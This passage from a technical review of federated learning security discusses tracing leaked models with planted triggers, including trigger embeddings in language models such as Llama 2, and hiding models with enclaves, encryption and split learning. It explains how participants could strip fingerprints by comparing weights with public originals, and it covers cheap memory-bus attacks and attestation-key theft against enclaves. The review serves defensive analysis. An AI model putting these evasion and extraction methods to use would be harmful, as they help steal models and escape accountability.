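A method designed to remove backdoors did better at preventing tracing. On CIFAR-10, it reduced successful tracing from 100% to 90% and accuracy from 88.6% to 85.1%. A leaker might accept that loss of accuracy, but would still have had a 90% chance of being caught in these tests. On FMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, tracing fell from 96.7% to 70%, but accuracy fell from 91.2% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-100, tracing stayed at 100%.

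Two participants who work together can do better by subtracting one copy from the other to locate the fingerprints, since 99% of their parameters are identical. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving each participant different parameters throughout the model, as in personalised federated learning. They did not test this defence against colluding participants.

### Fingerprints in language models

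Zhao and colleagues found a simpler way to avoid the averaging problem for language models. Participants who train only a small set of added parameters don't change or send back the model's embeddings (the stored numbers for each word), so the server never averages them. In EmbTracker, the server trains one special embedding that triggers a chosen output, then assigns it to a different word in each participant's copy.

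With ten participants, a leaked copy gave the chosen output for over 95% of test inputs containing its own trigger word, across eleven datasets. Other participants' trigger words worked less than 10% of the time in the two question-answering tests for which Zhao and colleagues plotted the comparison. After further training, the copy's own trigger word still worked close to or above 90% of the time in almost all cases. The mark also survived pruning of up to 30% of the parameters. Pruning more than that left the model no better at its task than before the federation trained it.

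These tests assume that participants don't know about the mark and don't collude. But the experiments used models such as Llama 2, whose original parameters anyone can download. A suspicious participant could compare the embeddings in its copy with the originals, find the word whose embedding differs, and restore the original value. This would be much harder if the owner had never published the starting model, which is also when a leak would harm the owner most.

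### What a fingerprint proves

The tracing rates come from models that carried a fingerprint. TraMark's test can wrongly match a model without one, because it looks for the digit with the highest accuracy, and some digit always comes first. Xu and colleagues put the chance of a false match with a given participant at one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for a ten-class model. With ten classes and ten participants, the test would therefore match a participant even if nobody had leaked anything, unless the server also required a high minimum accuracy.

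A correct match identifies the copy, but not the person who took it. A thief may have stolen it by breaking into the participant's computer. The server's operator also has every marked copy, so a dishonest employee could leak one and let a participant take the blame. Both schemes assume that the server's operator is honest.

Fingerprinting also gives up some privacy, because TraMark's server has to keep each participant's values in the reserved part separate, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. Xu and colleagues accept this loss of anonymity in exchange for accountability. A fingerprint helps only if outsiders can access the copy. If a bank uses the model only inside its own offices, nobody else can send it a trigger.

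### Whether participants are entitled to a copy

Participants are arguably entitled to keep a copy of the model because they helped to build it. Lin and colleagues describe use of the final model as compensation for training it. On this view, a hospital that saves the model is taking its compensation, and it commits a breach only if it agreed not to copy the model.

The objection is convincing for keeping and using a copy. In ordinary Federated Averaging, the server deliberately sends the model to participants, and a group of hospitals may have started the project so that each could use the result. Calling every saved copy a theft assumes that someone else owns the model. Xu and colleagues assume this, saying that the server is the owner in many cross-silo projects. Other schemes assume shared ownership. In FedIPR, for example, each participant adds its own mark to the model so that it can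 later prove its claim.

Contributing data gives a participant a weaker claim to sell a copy of the model than to use it. A hospital that supplied a tenth of the data has a good claim to use the model, but the rest came from hospitals that may not want a competitor to have it. If the federation began with a company's language model, the buyer also gets that company's earlier work. Data protection law still applies if the model contains personal data, regardless of the agreement.

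The objection doesn't excuse free-riding or sabotage. If participants earn the model in return for contributing, a free-rider takes it without doing the work, and a saboteur deprives the others of what they earned. Both also deceive the server about what they are sending.

Besides requiring confidentiality, an agreement should therefore state who owns the starting model and the improvements, whether participants may keep versions saved during training, and whether they may use the final model to serve paying customers or after leaving the group. It should also define what counts as a sufficient contribution, so that a member with very little data can know whether the others will regard it as a free-rider.

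## Hiding the model from the devices that train it

Contract terms can forbid participants from selling or reusing the model, but the model stays readable on every participant's device. To stop participants from reading it, an operator can run the training in a trusted execution environment, encrypt the parameters, or change the training so that no participant needs the complete model.

### Protected areas and proof of what runs in them

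A trusted execution environment keeps even the operating system out of its protected area, often called an enclave. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single application (*YAVIN*, 2026). AMD's SEV encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) with that machine's own key. Many phones and small devices have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world.

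Before it sends the model, the server needs evidence that it is dealing with a real enclave and not with a program that imitates one. Remote attestation provides this evidence. In federated learning it could work like this:

1. The device loads the training program into an enclave, and the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program's code.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
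3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key. It signs with an attestation key that is supposed never to leave the chip.
4. The server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the fingerprint against that of the approved program.
5. If both match, the server encrypts the model with the public key and sends it. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

Chip makers handle the signing differently. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), Intel's newer system, TDX, signs with an attestation key that Intel manages, while AMD's system signs on the device with keys unique to each chip. In both cases the server can trace the signature to the manufacturer, so the scheme depends on the signing key staying secret.

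If all the training took place in such an enclave, the participant would supply data and get nothing readable back. It couldn't calculate input gradients, subtract one global model from the next or keep a usable copy. It also couldn't write its own update, because the enclave would run only the approved program. The participant could still feed that program false data.

Small devices rarely have enough enclave memory to train a whole model. Queyrut and colleagues put the memory of TrustZone enclaves at up to 30 MB in some settings, while transformers, the type of network behind current language models, often exceed 500 MB. Training even a model of five million parameters would take 20 MB for the parameters and another 20 MB for their gradients, plus space for the layer outputs that back-propagation needs. A program could move pieces of the model in and out of the enclave, but this takes time.

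Enclaves are also slow, mostly because they can't use the device's graphics processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for a model that makes predictions entirely inside an enclave. That may be acceptable for a phone charging overnight, but not for a vehicle that has to recognise a road sign. Most designs therefore protect only part of the model.

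### Breaking the chain rule

Pelta, the defence that Queyrut and colleagues propose against the road-sign attack, hides only the layers nearest the input. The spam filter from the earlier example shows why this might be enough. Its score can come from two layers:

h₁ = x₁ − x₂

h₂ = x₁ + 0.5x₃

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

On its way to the input gradient, back-propagation first finds the gradient with respect to (h₁, h₂). For the message that scored 0.4, this is (−0.40, −0.40). The chain rule multiplies these numbers by the rates at which h₁ and h₂ change with each input, and adds the results:

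- for x₁: −0.40 × 1 − 0.40 × 1 = −0.80
- for x₂: −0.40 × (−1) = 0.40
- for x₃: −0.40 × 0.5 = −0.20

This is the same input gradient as before. If the first layer is in an enclave, the attacker gets only (−0.40, −0.40). The attacker then knows that lowering h₁ and h₂ would let the message through, but not which features of the message to change.

In general, the input gradient is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇ₕL

where J, called the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which the hidden layers' outputs change with the inputs. Pelta keeps J in the enclave, along with the parameters and intermediate values from which an attacker could work it out. Hiding a layer in the middle of the network would not help. The device has to pass correct gradients back to the earlier layers in order to train them, so the attacker could pick up the gradient on the input side of the hidden layer and continue from there.

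### The test on shielded models

Queyrut and colleagues took 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet that each model classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack was 100%. They then attacked each model with and without the shield, changing each colour value in the CIFAR-10 images by at most about 3% of its range. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three of the models still classified correctly, first without the shield and then with it. ViT-L/16 is a transformer for images, while ResNet-56 and BiT-M-R101x3 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

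| Attack | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-56 | BiT-M-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 57.2 → 99.3 | 23.9 → 75.6 | 84.8 → 90.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 1.2 → 99.2 | 0.0 → 81.3 | 0.0 → 74.1 |
| Momentum method, which carries over earlier directions | 6.2 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 95.9 | 0.0 → 83.1 |
| Carlini and Wagner, which also keeps the change small | 0.0 → 99.1 | 0.0 → 95.2 | 0.0 → 98.0 |
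| Automatic projected gradient descent, which adjusts its own step size | 0.0 → 90.6 | 0.0 → 57.1 | 0.0 → 57.3 |

The shield protects the transformer almost completely against ordinary projected gradient descent, but the automatic version of that attack still fools the shielded ResNet-56 on 43% of the images. Queyrut and colleagues explain a similar difference in another test by noting that the attacker can still see the gradient just outside the enclave, which in a convolutional network keeps the layout of the picture. An attacker who stretches this gradient to the size of the image gets a rough idea of where to make changes. They suggest hiding more layers in such models.

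Another test paired two models, ViT-L/16 and BiT-M-R101x3, with one chosen at random to classify each image. An attack designed for such pairs reduced the pair's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.2% when neither model was shielded, but only to 98.8% when both were. When only ViT-L/16 was shielded, the pair's accuracy was 49.7%. The attack then concentrated on BiT-M-R101x3, whose own accuracy fell from 25.2% to 0.3%.

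Unlike adversarial training, the shield does not reduce accuracy on clean images, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The researchers estimate that it needs less than 16 MB of enclave memory for both models together. An earlier paper, *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023), gives an estimate of 28.96 MB for the same pair with a slightly different shield, which would nearly fill a 30 MB enclave.

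### What the attacker did not try

The researchers simulated an enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attack program. They did not measure speed, though they expect each exchange with an enclave to take microseconds to milliseconds. They also assumed that nothing leaks from the enclave, for instance through timing or power use. The test therefore does not show how much delay a real enclave would add or how secure its hardware would be, but the attacker's weakness affects the accuracy figures more than these omissions do.

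The attacker replaced the missing part of the chain rule with a substitute that had random parameters. Queyrut and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the first layers' parameters, but many federations fine-tune a public model that anyone can download. Fine-tuning may change the first layers only a little, so a real attacker could use the original layers to build a better substitute. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that the operator could train its own first layers, though this would lose some of the benefit of using a public model.

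They also expect the attacker to run out of time, since each round makes the previous model obsolete. In the earlier experiment with saved copies, however, attacks prepared on old versions usually still worked on the finished model.

The attacker can also send chosen inputs to the enclave and read its outputs. Queyrut and colleagues explain that the output of the last hidden layer has to leave the enclave so that the rest of the model can continue the calculation. In the spam filter, the attacker can enter the message (1, 0, 0) and read (h₁, h₂) = (1, 1), which gives the two rates for x₁. The messages (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return (−1, 0) and (0, 0.5), which give the rates for x₂ and x₃ and complete the hidden layer.

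The part of ViT-L/16 that Pelta hides has the same simple form. It multiplies each patch of the image by a fixed matrix and adds fixed numbers that depend on the patch's position. An attacker who can choose the images and read the output could find the matrix by the same method. Queyrut and colleagues thought hiding a couple of operations would probably prevent this reconstruction, but they did not test it. Hiding a later operation that isn't a simple multiplication and addition would make the algebra harder, but it would also use more enclave memory.

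Without reconstructing anything, an attacker can estimate one entry of the input gradient by slightly raising one number in the input, running the model and measuring how the output changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an attack of ten steps would take about 31,000 predictions per image. An online service could limit that many queries, but nobody limits how often attackers run the model on their own devices. Queyrut and colleagues state that Pelta does not defend against attacks of this type, which need only the model's outputs.

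### Why masked gradients make weak defences

Pelta is a form of gradient masking, a type of defence with a bad record. Gradient masking deprives an attacker of useful gradients but leaves the model just as easy to fool. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to below 10%, and one partially. A model with ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

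One of the new attacks handles a step that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the step normally in the forward pass, then replaces it in the backward pass with a similar function that does have a gradient. For example, some defences clean up an image before classifying it. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if this step changed nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, but following it over many updates still produces an adversarial example.

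The attackers in Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study knew every parameter of the defences they broke, while Pelta's attacker doesn't know the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues rely on this difference, and the 2018 results indeed don't carry over directly. But the attack works best when attackers can run the real step forward, which they can do when the enclave is on their own device. They can then train the substitute for the backward step on as many input-output pairs as they like. Queyrut and colleagues leave this to future work and cite research that found limits to such training.

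Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients rather than because the model is hard to fool. One sign is that a single gradient step does more damage than many steps, although many steps should never do worse. Pelta's results for ResNet-56 show this pattern. The model still classified 75.6% of the images correctly after the single step and 81.3% after projected gradient descent, which takes many steps. Pelta masks gradients on purpose, so these high figures mainly measure how badly a random substitute works. They are best read as an upper limit on the protection because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker has to find only one method that works.

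### Filling in the missing layers

Partial shields also do badly against attackers who want a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five types and tested one of each. Their attacker:

1. works out the network's structure
2. downloads a public model with the same structure
3. copies the victim's exposed parameters into it
4. trains the result on a small number of the victim's answers, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples.

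They ran the attack on three networks, each with four image collections, and compared the stolen models' accuracy with that of a model stolen when everything was in the enclave.

| What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the stolen model, relative to full hiding |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 times |
| First four layers | 4.03 times |
| Last layer | 3.92 times |
| The largest 1% of parameters | 3.91 times |
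| A random fifth of the layers | 3.76 times |
| Simple non-linear steps, with the other layers scrambled | 4.28 times |
| Everything | 1.00 times |

The design that hides the first layers is closest to Pelta. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, the stolen model classified 93.9% of images correctly when the first layers were hidden, compared with 95.9% when nothing was hidden and 19.9% when everything was. Scrambling the parameters did no better, because the attacker used the public model to recover 95% of them.

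The study covers the theft of finished models and membership inference, but doesn't test evasion or federated training. It still weakens Pelta's main premise, because it shows that a public model can help an attacker fill in what the enclave hides. A stolen model also has no missing layers, so the attacker can calculate its full input gradients, use them to create adversarial examples, and try those on other participants.

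Hiding more layers helps, but the amount needed is hard to predict. For one network, matching the protection of full hiding on CIFAR-10 required running the whole computation inside the enclave, but less than 40% was enough on another image dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that, in the designs they tested, the owner trains the whole model on private data before dividing it, which leaves traces of the data throughout the model.

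Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice, which divides the model before training. A public model stays outside the enclave unchanged, and the owner trains only small added parts, which stay inside. Stolen models were 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen under full hiding. TEESlice added less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier designs, and the protected model lost no accuracy. The idea would suit federations that already train only a small set of added parameters. However, TEESlice was built to protect predictions, and training the added parts on phones would put more load on the enclave. It may also do little against evasion, since the attacker can calculate gradients through the public part.

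### Opening the enclave

All these designs assume that the enclave itself is secure. In 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on server chips in which the attacker fits a small device between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the memory traffic can learn to recognise values without the key. Fixing this requires new hardware.

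The equipment for these attacks is cheap. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. The TEE.fail equipment costs under $1,000 and works on newer servers, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers extracted attestation keys from some fully updated machines.

A stolen attestation key undermines step 3 of the attestation procedure. Whoever holds the key can sign a report about an enclave that doesn't exist, and the server will then encrypt the model for a program running in ordinary memory. Stealing a key doesn't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server chips.

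In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel treats physical attacks of this kind as outside what its technology is meant to prevent. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix for TEE.fail. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

Intel's position is at least workable for cloud computing because, as *TEE Anchor* points out, customers can rely on the data centre's guards and locked doors. Federated learning lacks that protection because the participant who owns the machine may be the attacker. A hospital that wanted to read a hidden model could open its own server without anyone noticing, and it would also have the control over the operating system that TEE.fail requires.

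The attacks provide less evidence about phones. They target Intel and AMD server chips, not the TrustZone chips that Pelta assumes, and most phones have no memory slot where an attacker could insert a device. The lack of a slot is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't show that phone enclaves would withstand an attack designed for them.

### Training on encrypted parameters

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. The two-parameter model from the first worked round shows how a participant could use this to train. Write [a] for the encrypted form of a. The server sends [a] and [b], and A, whose only example is (1, 3), calculates its encrypted error:

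[error] = 1 × [a] + [b] − 3

With a = 1 and b = 0, the error is −2, but A sees it only in encrypted form. A multiplies the encrypted error by −0.1 to get the encrypted change for b, then multiplies that result by its x to get the encrypted change for a. It sends both changes to the server without learning a, b or its own update.

A deep network is much harder to train under encryption. The device has to multiply the second layer's encrypted parameters by the first layer's encrypted outputs, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes far more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. The device also has to use additions and multiplications to approximate steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Zhang and colleagues rule out this kind of encryption for phones and small connected devices because it takes too much computing power. The server holds the key in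 this example and could decrypt A's update, so the participants would still need secure aggregation.

Many "encrypted" federated systems hide the participants' updates from the server rather than the model from the participants. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) encrypts the updates so that the server can check and combine them without reading them individually. The participants still receive the combined model, as they do with secure aggregation.

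### Exchanging predictions

Participants can also learn from each other without sharing parameters, so there is no global model for them to read. Each one trains its own model, whose structure the others needn't know, and runs it on a public set of unlabelled examples. The server averages the predictions, and each participant then trains its model to reproduce the averages.

Sending predictions instead of the model can reduce traffic. Predictions for 10,000 images in ten classes take about 0.4 MB at four bytes per number, compared with 20 MB for a model with five million parameters. But the participants need public examples that resemble their private data. Such examples are easy to find for photographs but not for hospital records.

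Predictions also reveal something about the models behind them, as the worked round shows. After training, A, B and C have the parameters (1.2, 0.2), (0.8, −0.1) and (1.5, 0.2). For the public inputs 0 and 2, their weighted average predictions are

at x = 0: ¼ × 0.2 + ¼ × (−0.1) + ½ × 0.2 = 0.125

at x = 2: ¼ × 2.6 + ¼ × 1.5 + ½ × 3.2 = 2.625

The first number is b, and half the difference between the two is a = 1.25. These are the parameters that Federated Averaging produced, so anyone who sees two averaged predictions can recover the model the participants meant not to share. Two predictions are enough only because the model is a straight line, which has two parameters. For a large network, the predictions give only an approximate copy. But all the participants train their models to give the same predictions, so an adversarial example made on one model may still fool another, especially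 if their networks are similar.

### Splitting the model

In split learning, the device runs the model's first layers and sends their outputs to the server, which runs the rest, calculates the loss and sends back the gradient at the point where the model is split. A participant never receives the server's layers, so it can't sell the whole model. The device doesn't need much computing power, but it needs a connection for every batch of data instead of only at the start and end of a round.

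This arrangement is the reverse of Pelta, and it gives poor protection against evasion. Suppose the device holds the first layer of the spam filter and the server holds the second. During training, the server returns the gradient at the first layer's output, (−0.40, −0.40). The device knows its own layer, so it can use the chain rule to get the full input gradient, (−0.80, 0.40, −0.20). The server could limit or inspect such requests, but they look like ordinary training.

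Another way to hide the model is to divide it among the participants. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) studies large language models that volunteers train together, with each volunteer's machine running one block of consecutive layers. The aim is to charge for use of the model and pay the volunteers from the income, which would be impossible if any volunteer could leave with the whole model.

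A volunteer can still collect every block of a divided model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long and colleagues therefore keep changing the blocks so that ones from different times don't fit together. Suppose the first block multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so the whole model multiplies by 6.

| Time | First block | Second block | Whole model |
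|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After scaling by 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| After scaling by a further 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 | 6 |

The product of the two blocks is always 6. An attacker who takes the first block at the second time step and the second block at the third gets 10 × 1.2 = 12. The attacker could guess the correction in this example, but in a real model each change is a random matrix T, which is much harder to guess. One machine multiplies its block by T, the machine with the next block multiplies by the inverse of T, and both then discard the matrix. Because these two machines briefly hold the latest matrix, new machines have to wait two changes before they can join.

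With p for the attacker's share of the machines, R for the number of copies of each block and S for the number of blocks, the chance of collecting a matching set within T_s changes is roughly

(T_s − 2) × (3pR)^S

If an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines and the model is split into eight blocks with ten copies of each, the attacker's chance of collecting every block is below one in a million, even after a million changes. If the blocks never changed, the same attacker could expect to collect them all after about a hundred reassignments.

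In tests on language models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 changes barely affected output quality. Changing the blocks added 1.6% to training time. When Long and colleagues tried to repair a mismatched set by further training, they needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch. A thief would therefore save at most 40% of that training, which is still worth something if the training costs millions.

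The method doesn't transfer easily to phones or hospitals. It assumes so many participants that no attacker can hold every block of the model at once. If five hospitals used it, each would hold a large part of the model, and a few of them together might hold all of it. The data also pass through layers on other participants' machines. This is acceptable for public text, but a hospital would be sending out intermediate values computed from patients' records, which may reveal a good deal about the patients.

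| Approach | What a participant can't read | Main cost or condition | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in an enclave | All parameters | Up to 50 times slower | Enclave with enough memory |
| Pelta | The first layers | Up to 16 MB of enclave memory, speed unknown | TrustZone or similar |
| TEESlice | The privately trained parts | Tested only for predictions | Enclave and graphics processor |
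| Encrypted parameters | All parameters | Very heavy computation | Too demanding for small devices |
| Exchanged predictions | Other participants' models | Suitable public examples | Any device that can train its own model |
| Split learning | The server's layers | Constant connection | Weak devices are enough |
| Unextractable models | All blocks but its own | A large crowd, and data that may leave the device | Machines able to run part of a large model |

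### Imitating a hidden model

Even a perfectly hidden model has to give answers to be usable, and an attacker can train a substitute on those answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the whole model in an enclave that returned only the predicted class, and they limited the attacker to querying fewer than 500 CIFAR-10 images. The substitutes classified 15–24% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

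This result overstates the protection the defence gives, because it depends on a limit on questions. A participant with the enclave on its own device can ask one question per second and collect 86,400 answers a day, more than 170 times the limit. Evasion also doesn't always require answers, because an attacker with enough data of its own can train a substitute model on that data, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

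An enclave could limit the number of queries it answers. This might work for a model that a hospital uses a few dozen times a day. A roadside camera that classifies 30 frames per second makes about 2.6 million predictions a day in normal use, so a limit low enough to prevent imitation would also stop the camera from working.
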